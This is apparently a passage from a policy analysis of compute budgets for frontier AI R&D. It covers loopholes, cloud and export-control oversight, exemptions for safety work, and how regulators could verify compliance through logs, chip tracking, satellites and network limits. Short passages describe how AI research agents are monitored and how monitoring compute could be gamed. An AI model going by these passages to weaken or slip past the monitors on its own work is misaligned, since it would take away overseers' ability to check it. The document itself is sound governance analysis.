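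The two loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are external compute and the misclassification of research. Both can arise without an outright lie. For example, a team that has run out of compute might order data from a supplier without anyone thinking to count the purchase toward the company's research total. Dean and Larsen want each published report to state explicitly that the company does not use outside compute in this way, which would give executives a reason to ask their staff about it before signing.

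Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys, the queries it sends to other companies' models, and the work it gives to partners. If a supplier won't reveal how much compute it used, the developer could estimate the amount from the price. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $400 million would buy at most about 2.8×10^26 FLOP. The regulator could count that amount of compute against the developer's budget unless the supplier showed that part of the money went to people who wrote or checked the data. Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because an auditor can check an invoice even when the compute behind it is unknown.

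Estimating compute from price works badly when the supplier is a rival with a better model. Suppose the developer pays $50 million for a rival's answers to use as training data, and 40% of the price covers compute. Generating the answers would then take about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, less than 1% of the developer's compute budget. But, as with any distillation teacher, this charge leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train the rival's model. Charging the developer for that whole training run would be far too much, since thousands of other customers use the same model.

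The AI Futures Project would avoid the calculation by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' conversations. This rule is simple, and it is probably right for data from a rival's leading model. It may be stricter than necessary for contractors, because a regulator can count the compute they use on commissioned work against the developer's budget. The ban would also need a definition of AI-generated data, which is hard to write when human contractors use AI tools to produce their answers.

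The problem is smaller if the developer downloads a free model and runs it on chips that it owns or rents, because the compute used to generate the data then appears in the developer's own logs.

A developer could also use a rival's models for research, and the rival would report that work as serving a customer. Lifland points out that auditors would have to make sure that a company isn't using other companies' models for its own AI R&D. By the formula used earlier, a 15% share cap would reduce progress to 23% of its former speed if AI agents did all the research labour on the developer's own capped compute. If the developer instead hired as much labour as before from a rival's agents, and the budget didn't count it, progress would fall only to 51%.

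When a developer hires agents to do capabilities R&D, a regulator could charge their compute to the developer's budget, again estimating it from the price. The developer's purchase records would show most of this spending. Its employees might still use a rival's programming assistant through personal accounts, but a company would struggle to do a large part of its research that way without many people knowing.

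### What a cloud company can see

The idea of using cloud companies as a check on AI developers predates the current proposals for compute budgets. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compared cloud companies to banks, which identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments. A cloud company could record who uses its chips, check what customers have told the government, and cut off those that break the rules. The paper's proposal focuses on the few customers building the most advanced models.

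Besides billing records, cloud companies already have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that the companies could probably use this technical data to estimate how much compute a job used and to tell a large training run from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. They warn that customers may try to disguise their work, so the methods for recognising it would have to withstand such attempts.

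A cloud company's records can confirm how many chip-hours a developer used and roughly how many went to large training runs, but a budget on capabilities R&D also depends on what the rest were used for. Without access to the developer's code and data, the company can't confirm what data a model trained on or whether a particular safety test took place. It would presumably also struggle to distinguish an agent that improves the developer's training software from one that writes software for a paying customer, because both are inference. To classify the rest of the compute, the regulator would need the developer's own logs.

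Some developers are part of the company that runs the data centres. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its compute use as internal. Google would then have to record the compute it supplies to DeepMind as if DeepMind were an outside customer. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers may move their work to countries with looser rules, so governments would have to adopt similar requirements. Rival governments in a treaty might also not trust reports from each other's cloud companies.

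### Customer identification in American law

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI, would have created some of these records. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to American customers who used compute on the scale of frontier models. In January 2024 the department proposed detailed rules to implement the order, but it does not appear to have finalized them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

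Until recently, export controls did not cover rented chips either. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

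Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) presents renting as an opportunity for regulators because it allows more flexible and precise controls than exporting chips does. A cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, but a government can't easily recall an exported chip.

Two rules from 2026 apply this idea to particular customers. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

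The other rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

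"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or across a group of linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance work among themselves. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several data centres check whether their sites count as linked.

Parts of this rule would be useful for a compute budget. It identifies the account holder's ultimate parent, and it prevents a cloud company from dividing one customer's work among connected buildings. The threshold is also low enough for this purpose, because 760 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, or half a percent of the example developer's budget.

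But the rule does not appear to add up what a customer rents from unconnected cloud companies, and it measures capacity instead of use over a year. It also applies only to customers with ties to the listed countries. No general American rule appears to require cloud companies to identify their domestic customers or report how much compute those customers use. To enforce a budget on American developers, the government would need those reports from every large cloud company and an agency to add them up by customer.

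## Deciding which research and services are exempt

A budget for capabilities R&D counts only some kinds of work, so a regulator has to determine both who directed a job and what it was for. Every exemption protects useful work, but it also lets developers relabel capabilities research as exempt.

How much this matters depends on how far the exempt work really improves capabilities. Suppose the example developer is under a 15% share cap and uses another 25% of its compute for exempt safety research. With labour unchanged, Greenblatt's formula gives these results:

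| Part of the exempt compute that works as capabilities R&D | Effective share for capabilities R&D | Speed of research compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 51% |
| One fifth | 20% | 58% |
| Half | 27.5% | 67% |
| All | 40% | 80% |

Even an honest company could end up in the second row, because safety research has side effects. A dishonest company would aim for the last row, where the cap slows research by a fifth instead of a half.

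### What a definition has to do

Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capabilities R&D. First, cutting the compute used for activities that fall under the definition should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should remain true even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the label. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

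Their draft exempts access for outside users and what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the line between exempt and counted work proves hard to apply, they would drop one or both of the narrow exemptions. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to identify exactly which work will improve AI. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities R&D than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they care little about how the definition treats activities that use little compute.

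That preference makes sense for a cap. If the regulator wrongly counts a safety project, the developer loses a known part of its budget, whereas if it wrongly exempts a category, developers can use any amount of compute there. But a safety project that counts has to compete with capabilities research for the same allowance, and a company racing its rivals would often choose the capabilities research.

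The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield think it passes all three tests, but it makes the size of the budget hard to set. Suppose the regulator wants to limit the example developer to 2×10^27 FLOP of capabilities R&D a year. The developer normally uses another 3.4×10^27 FLOP for customers, safeguard classifiers and other R&D. If the budget covers all of this, at 5.4×10^27 FLOP, the developer can turn its customers away and do 2.7 times as much capabilities R&D as the regulator wanted. If the budget is only 2×10^27 FLOP, the developer can't serve its present customers even if it does no research.

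Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Counting all compute is still a useful fallback if a regulator can't police any exemption.

### Safety research

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They define other R&D as research with minimal effects on capabilities. The two definitions overlap, since a project with a very small positive effect fits both, and a strict reading of "any" would cover the compute used for most safety research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

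There are good reasons to be strict about mixed work. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as safety research, to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. The same could happen with research on supervising AI agents. A program that reliably finds mistakes in an agent's work makes the agent safer to use, but a developer can also use it to reward good work in training, which makes the agent more capable.

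A strict exemption would cover work such as checking whether a finished model deceives its users. Research that mixes safety and capabilities would count against the budget, and there may be a lot of it, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed. A regulator could soften the rule by counting only half the compute used for mixed research, but companies would then claim a safety purpose for much of their ordinary research unless the law also capped how much could be counted this way.

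### Testing and monitoring

Tests of a model's dangerous abilities need little compute. To run a model, a developer needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Take a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, and test it on 100,000 tasks of a million tokens each. That comes to

10^5 × 10^6 × 2×10^12 = 2×10^23 FLOP,

or a ten-thousandth of a budget of 2×10^27 FLOP. If the developer repeated the whole set a hundred times during the year, on different versions of its models, it would use 1% of the budget.

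A regulator could therefore count testing like everything else and do little harm. But a developer close to its limit might skip tests to save compute for research. A separate allowance of 1%, for testing only, would remove that temptation. The allowance should have a ceiling because developers use similar tests to find out which experiments improved a model. Successful attempts at test tasks also make good training data, so the developer should have to count any attempts it later trains on toward its limit.

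Monitoring is different because the need for it grows with the work it covers. If the compute for monitoring research agents came out of the research budget, a developer would have a reason to monitor them less. Dean and Larsen propose logging which job each monitor is watching, and a regulator could use those records to exempt monitoring up to a fixed ratio, for example 10% of the compute used by the monitored work. Without a ratio, a developer could use the exemption to do more research by having a large model read everything its research agents write and suggest corrections, which would count as monitoring but also improve the research.

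### Customers

If compute used to serve customers counted against the research budget, a developer might keep its best models to itself. Most of this compute can safely be exempt, provided that the developer doesn't use the results in its research.

Conversations that a company trains on count as capabilities R&D under Dean and Larsen's definition, even if the company paraphrases them first. But a company could search all its customers' conversations and train on only the best tenth, and it is unclear how many of the searched conversations should count. If the regulator counted them all, as the European Commission counts rejected samples of synthetic data, the example developer would have to count all 210,000 H100-equivalents that serve customers against its allowance of 150,000 under a 15% cap. That seems too harsh, since customers would have had those conversations anyway. The AI Futures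 Project's ban on training on customer data is easier to check and avoids the question.

Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no transcript of their conversations with the model. For these accounts, Dean and Larsen's log would show the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no text. A developer that honors these agreements can't train on the conversations, but an auditor can't tell from the log whether such an account belongs to a bank or to the developer's own researchers. A regulator could require the developer to match each large account of this kind to an outside company that pays for it, and count any unmatched account's usage toward the developer's compute budget.

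Product development is the weakest candidate for an exemption. Some of it, such as building a phone app, uses so little compute that it doesn't need an exemption. Training a model to write better code for customers uses a lot of compute, and it would also improve the code that the developer's own research agents write.

### Universities and public laboratories

Even the largest public research clusters are small beside the example developer. Isambard-AI in Bristol and JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which both began work in 2025, use Nvidia's GH200, whose AI processor is about as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, their yearly totals would be:

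| Cluster | H100-equivalents | FLOP a year | Share of the example developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University's 2024 AI cluster | 300 | 3.7×10^24 | 0.03% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 6.8×10^25 | 0.5% |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 3.0×10^26 | 2.4% |
| Example developer | 1,000,000 | 1.25×10^28 | 100% |

JUPITER has about 0.15% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the time.

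A regulator could exempt academic research by name, but companies would then have a reason to fund institutes and move work into them. It would be simpler to set a floor and exempt everyone who uses less compute than that, whatever they use it for. A floor of 10^25 FLOP a year is about what 800 H100s would perform in that time at 40% utilisation. The whole Princeton cluster would fall below it. So would most projects on the big public machines, because many research groups share them and each group would be counted only for its own use. A project that took half of JUPITER for a year would use fifteen times the floor, and a regulator would have good reason to ask about it.

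A developer could still try to exploit the floor, but it would need 200 separate institutes to add a second budget of 2×10^27 FLOP, and any work it commissioned from them would count against its own budget. A floor of 10^26 FLOP would be riskier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that to train, so a small company could train a model of the same size without reporting anything.

The floor matters more under a share cap than under a fixed total. A university that used 1.1×10^25 FLOP a year would be far below a fixed limit of 2×10^27 FLOP. But universities use nearly all their compute for research, so a 15% cap would cut this one's research to less than 2×10^24 FLOP because it had slightly exceeded the floor. To avoid that, the cap could apply only to compute above the first 10^25 FLOP. The same exemption would increase the example developer's research compute by about half a percent.

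### Judging individual jobs

In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is true of the amount of compute, but what it is used for is much harder to verify. Many experiments last only a few days, so governments can't approve each exempt project in advance the way the Montreal Protocol's parties approved essential uses.

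Dean and Larsen would have AI systems and people work together to classify jobs. For each research job, the company would record who owns it, what code and data it uses, which agent started it, and which other jobs it started. The links between jobs are especially useful because they let an auditor see when a project described as safety research starts a large training run, even if each entry looks innocent by itself.

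Anthropic has already used a similar method to estimate how much of its research AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy graded the degree of automation. Little depended on the grades. If they determined how much research Anthropic could do, an outside auditor would at least have to choose the model and write its instructions.

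Human experts could look at only a few cases. When Anthropic reviews its agents' work, software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 reach a person. Experts may also disagree. Before a budget takes effect, the regulator could ask two teams to classify the same few hundred jobs, then add up the compute used by the jobs they classify differently. If that total exceeded a few percent of the budget, the definition would fail Westover and Sheffield's third test.

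Dean and Larsen would also have each company publish descriptions of a random sample of exempt projects, for example 30 in each report. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it uses. By the formula used for New START's inspections, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including mislabelled research if such research uses 10% of the exempt compute, and a 26% chance if it uses 1%. With a new sample every two weeks, mislabelled research would almost certainly be included within a year, even if it used only 1%.

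Readers still have to recognise that the project is mislabelled, and they rely on a description written by the company. If they recognised only one mislabelled project in five, the 96% chance would fall to 45% per report. The chance would be higher if the auditor wrote the descriptions from the logs and code.

A fixed quota limits the damage when all this fails. The developer may exempt safety research up to, say, 5% of its compute, and any safety research beyond that counts against the budget. Under a 15% cap, at most 20% of compute could then go to capabilities R&D, which means research at 58% of its former speed. But the quota also restricts real safety research. If AI agents became good at that research, a developer might want to use far more than 5% of its compute for it, and the regulator would presumably want the same.

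### Publishing exempt research

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgments by having companies publish the work. Companies know much more about their research than a regulator can, and can describe mixed work in whichever way suits them. Publication reduces their incentive to do so, because a company that does capabilities research under this rule pays for all the compute while its competitors get the results for free. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $175 million a year.

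By default, companies would publish the code and results of every job run on the exempt compute. They could withhold types of code that outside auditors had approved for secrecy in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see complete records of the work and have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

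For a related rule on which models companies may use in research, the group also suggests that companies could be barred from doing safety research on the rest of their compute. An auditor would then only have to check where a job ran. But a company could no longer do any safety research in private, even when the results would help an attacker.

The incentive is strong but incomplete. A company would see its own results first, and might choose projects that help its models more than its rivals'. It could also hide a valuable result in a vast amount of code. The auditors could partly address these problems by requiring a plain summary of each project and setting a short deadline for publication.

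A larger problem is that publication spreads any progress on capabilities that does occur. Suppose five equal developers all follow the AI Futures Project's plan, so that each has 5% of its compute for capabilities R&D and gets help worth another 5% from its own safety research. If every developer used everything the others published, and no two projects overlapped, that help would be worth 25% instead of 5%, and capabilities research would run at about 70% of its former speed instead of 43%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because many projects would overlap and some results would work only on one company's models. It is still a reason to watch what companies publish and to adjust the minimum if capabilities advance too quickly.

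Publication could also reveal a company's best training methods, because useful safety experiments often run on its newest models and production code. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would respond by studying older or simpler systems, which would make the research less relevant. Descriptions of safeguards could help people get around them. And Chinese developers could read everything that American companies had to publish, so the group finds leaks of algorithms more acceptable under an international agreement than under American rules alone. It adds that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

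METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how much a company might want to withhold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and some of the redactions it asked for were hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. But METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A publication rule could require a similar table for each project, so that readers would know when an important part was missing.

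The AI Futures Project thinks another method would work about as well as publication. Auditors would confirm that the exempt compute was going to safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the required amount of safety research according to those gains. The company could keep its secrets, but this method would again require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

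Combining a publication exemption with a quota seems better than either alone. Safety research that a company publishes would be exempt without limit, at least until it began to noticeably speed up progress in capabilities. A quota of about 5% of compute would cover research that has to stay secret, and auditors would check a sample of it. The regulator would then have to judge individual projects only within that 5%, and even if it misjudged all of them, the effect would be limited.

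### From 6% to 25%

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer to have published a figure for safety's share of its research compute. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The share was about 12% among R&D work done by AI.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. Anthropic also points out that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so the share understates how much effort goes into safety. The estimates cover only one week, and the percentage would fall in any week when a large training run started, even if safety researchers kept all their compute. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

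The 6% is a share of R&D compute, while the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum is a share of all compute. Epoch AI estimated that R&D made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held in July 2026, safety research used about 3.6% of the company's total. Dean and Larsen's illustrative allocation is very similar. It gives other R&D 4% of all compute, or 6% of R&D compute.

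For the example developer, 4% is 40,000 H100-equivalents, and a 25% minimum would require 250,000. The increase needed depends heavily on what counts. Suppose the developer also has 100,000 H100-equivalents doing mixed research:

| What counts as safety | H100-equivalents now | More needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone | 40,000 | 210,000 |
| Safety research and safeguard classifiers | 80,000 | 170,000 |
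| Both of these and mixed research | 180,000 | 70,000 |

The developer could close two thirds of the gap by choosing the broadest definition, without reallocating any compute. Anthropic chose a narrow definition when no rule depended on the result. A law would have to fix the definition before it set the percentage. Leaving mixed work out of the safety total is the safer choice for both a minimum and a cap.

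Safety researchers may not be able to make good use of six times as much compute. The AI Futures Project says that some kinds of safety research need large amounts, for experiments or to improve monitoring while models run. Safety's higher share of the work done by AI also suggests that agents could use some of the increase. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate compute to outside safety organisations, but 250,000 H100-equivalents is about 46 times the size of Isambard-AI, and few charities could use even a small part of that.

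The case for exactly 25% is weak. The AI Futures Project offers it only as an example. The forum user ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, bases the same number on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The commitment would take effect when models reached 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the share would rise after that. ptd concedes that 25% would not be enough by the time models reached 205. The nuclear comparison shows that an industry can bear such a cost, but it is little help in estimating how much compute safety research needs.

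A fixed share for safety research may still be worth adopting early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless that research also advances capabilities. Even then, the AI Futures Project's starting minimum of 5% is low enough to limit the harm. The example developer would need only 10,000 more H100-equivalents to reach it, and the regulator could see what companies published before deciding whether to raise the minimum.

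## Checking compliance: full accounting compared with detecting large runs

To enforce a per-run limit, inspectors have to find every cluster large enough for a prohibited run and establish that none of them is being used for one. A budget requires full accounting, which means a complete inventory of the holder's chips and evidence that the chips did what the holder reports, including small experiments that no per-run limit would affect.

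Full accounting takes far more information than detecting large runs, but it can tolerate larger errors. If the example developer hides 1% of its compute, it does slightly more research than its budget allows. But that 1% is enough for a run of 1.25×10^26 FLOP, which a per-run limit may prohibit.

Full accounting and detecting large runs both involve searching for undeclared compute. Lifland argues that a company can get around nearly any restriction by ignoring it on chips that auditors can't see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this search into looking for unrecorded work in data centres that inspectors know about and looking for work in data centres they don't know about.

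### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

The allocation disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose is the most concrete plan for full accounting at a company. It has four steps.

The company first logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and owner or account. It also logs the code and data used in research jobs, and the model and tokens for inference. The logged jobs and idle time must add up to the total chip-hours available. In two weeks, a million H100-equivalents provide 336 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 330 million, the company has to explain the other 6 million, which is enough for about 8.5×10^24 FLOP.

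Idle time needs its own check, because a company could report busy chips as idle. The 70,000 idle H100-equivalents in the example allocation could perform 8.7×10^26 FLOP a year. Electricity meters would help detect this, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

In the second step, AI systems and staff classify the jobs, and the company converts hours on its different chips into a common unit and totals them for each use. Every two weeks it publishes the totals, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with serious penalties.

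The last step is an outside audit, and for its own plan the AI Futures Project wants auditors to have about as much access as a privileged employee. It also suggests that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them, combined with harsh government penalties, might be enough to verify a company's allocation.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version could verify a slowdown. A company under a strict cap would have strong reasons to cheat, and they list seven ways it might do so. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate is a judgment about a system that nobody appears to have built yet. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

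### What an error of 6% would allow

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a developer that reports 15% for capabilities R&D could really be using 21%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share could be only 15.9%. For the example developer, with labour unchanged, Greenblatt's formula gives these results:

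| | As reported | Error of 6 points of total compute | Error of 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for capabilities R&D | 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Speed of research compared with no cap | 51% | 60% | 53% |
| Hidden research in a year | None | 7.5×10^26 FLOP | 1.1×10^26 FLOP |

Even with the larger error, the cap still achieves most of the intended slowdown, with research running at 60% of its former speed instead of 51%. But 7.5×10^26 FLOP is enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP, and even the smaller error allows one.

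The largest share of its compute that a holder can hide without being able to break a per-run limit is

e = L / C,

where L is the limit and C is the holder's yearly compute. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, this is 8% for a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.8% for the example developer, and 0.08% for a country with 10 million. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the example developer could hide no more than 0.008%.

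This calculation assumes that the developer can use all its hidden compute for one run. That is realistic if it has a secret cluster, but much less so if the error consists of thousands of small, mislabeled experiments. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 H100-equivalents would take 49 days, and an auditor who examined every large job would probably notice it. Auditors should therefore report misclassified jobs and missing compute as separate errors, and state the largest group of chips whose work they could not explain.

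A regulator could allow for the error by setting a stricter cap. To be sure that nobody uses more than 15%, it would have to set the cap at 9%. This would heavily penalize honest developers, who would be left with 9% and do research at 41% of their former speed, while a developer that cheated as much as possible would use 15%. A similar adjustment would not work for a per-run limit, because lowering the limit on declared runs does not affect a run on hidden chips.

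The error matters more for fixed totals than the table suggests. An extra 7.5×10^26 FLOP is 37% of a budget of 2×10^27. A penalty scale that distinguishes overruns of 5% from larger ones would be useless with measurements this inaccurate. The regulator would instead have to punish false records, which are easier to prove than a small overrun.

Accidental errors are less worrying because they partly cancel out. If each two-week report is typically wrong by six points in a random direction, the average of 26 reports is typically wrong by

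6 / √26 ≈ 1.2 points.

Averaging doesn't cancel out a cheating company's errors, because they all favour the company. If nearly every mistake auditors find is in the company's favour, the mistakes are probably not accidents.

### Finding all the chips

At a single company, auditors can compare the inventory with purchase records, rental contracts and cloud companies' bills. They can also check electricity use, which would reveal a large secret fleet of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, so the example developer would need about a gigawatt, or somewhat less with newer chips. If auditors could match electricity to chips only to within 3%, however, they could miss 30,000 H100-equivalents, which perform 3.7×10^26 FLOP a year.

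Counting the world's chips is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites.

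Suppose that an agreement did much better than this and located 98.5% of the world's chips. The missing 1.5% would be about 303,000 chips. If each is as fast as an H100, they can perform

303,000 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3.15×10^7 s ≈ 3.8×10^27 FLOP

in a year, nearly twice the example developer's budget of 2×10^27. One owner with all of them in one place could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. If fifty owners had 6,000 each, none of them could finish such a run within a year. So inspectors need to know how the missing chips are distributed as well as how many there are.

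The missing share would also shrink as the world's stock grew. A million missing chips are 5% of today's stock. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year and inspectors tracked every new chip, the missing share would fall to 1.5% after one year and below 0.5% after two. This would help an agreement on national shares, because the hidden chips would matter less to the balance between countries each year, but it would do little for a per-run limit. Until they wore out, the million chips could still perform as many operations as the example developer's whole fleet, and better algorithms would make those operations more useful.

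Satellites can find the bigger sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last two columns assume 40% utilisation:

| H100-equivalents at the site | What is visible from above | FLOP in a year | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 1.25×10^27 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or chillers too large for an ordinary building of that size | 1.25×10^26 | 10 months |
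| 1,000 | Air-cooled units, hard to tell from those on other buildings | 1.25×10^25 | 8 years |
| 100 | Nothing noticeable, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 1.25×10^24 | 80 years |

Satellites therefore work quite well for checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small to recognise from orbit would need years to exceed it. They are nearly useless for a limit of 10^24, which a hundred H100s in a container could exceed in ten months. The 10,000 figure rests on one study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. One hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would add about 6% to a budget of 2×10^27 FLOP, and ten would add more than 60%.

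### Training spread over many sites

Scher and Thiergart (2024), writing for MIRI in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a ban on large runs would push violators to train covertly across many sites, perhaps with a few thousand chips at each. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. If inspectors know where every chip is, they don't have to guess which sites are being used for the same run.

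Koopmanschap and Barten list the monitoring threshold in MIRI's later draft treaty as just 16 H100s, which perform about 2×10^23 FLOP a year. A violator keeping every site below this threshold would need at least five sites running for a year to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 500 to reach 10^26. Coordinating 500 secret sites would be very difficult, but five would be much easier to hide. Enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's therefore still depends on accounting for almost every chip.

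New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors did this reliably, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

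When developers rent chips, cloud companies may be able to recognise a training run that has been split up. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation, and develop a way to detect this using what cloud companies can realistically observe. Splitting is mostly a problem for per-run limits, since a budget counts all the pieces.

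### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need evidence of how the holder uses them. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of each chip's work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million H100-hours a year, so the operator would have to account for all but 8% of them to rule out such a run.

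Inspectors can verify the registry by repeating part of the work. They pick segments of a declared job at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the segments in the registry are false, inspectors have to repeat 100 of them for a 63% chance of finding a false one. To repeat 1% of the example developer's work, inspectors would need their own cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, at about $175 million a year. Matching results show only that a job ran as described, so somebody would still have to decide whether it was capabilities research.

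Rival governments might not let inspectors see their code at all. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, based partly on interviews with 18 experts, so that an agreement would not depend on any single method. Three of the layers use equipment:

- security features built into the AI chips could record traces of their work for confidential analysis;
- network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so that a separate device can compare it with the declared work;
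- sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared jobs add up to the expected total.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All six are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They would not cover small laboratories, but they could cover small experiments inside a large data centre because the accounts for the whole site have to add up.

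If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the combined chance would be 98%. The three personnel layers alone would give 88%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if everyone who knows about the violation is loyal. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, a secret shared by 20 people has an 18% chance of coming out that year, and one shared by 200 has an 87% chance. Large runs are therefore easier to detect, because they need many staff. A small team that labels its capabilities research as safety research may go unreported for years.

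### Limits on the network

Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in a method that prevents large runs instead of detecting them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the group's connection to the outside would be very slow.

This works because training needs much more communication than answering questions does. Take a model with a trillion parameters. When several groups train it together, each has to share its changes to the model with the others. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 2×10^12 bytes. If the connection carries 10^6 bytes a second, sending the set takes

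2×10^12 / 10^6 = 2×10^6 s,

or 23 days, and a training run involves many thousands of such exchanges. Serving customers is hardly affected. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s can produce at most about 25,000 tokens a second with this model. At four bytes each, that is 100,000 bytes a second, a tenth of what the connection can carry.

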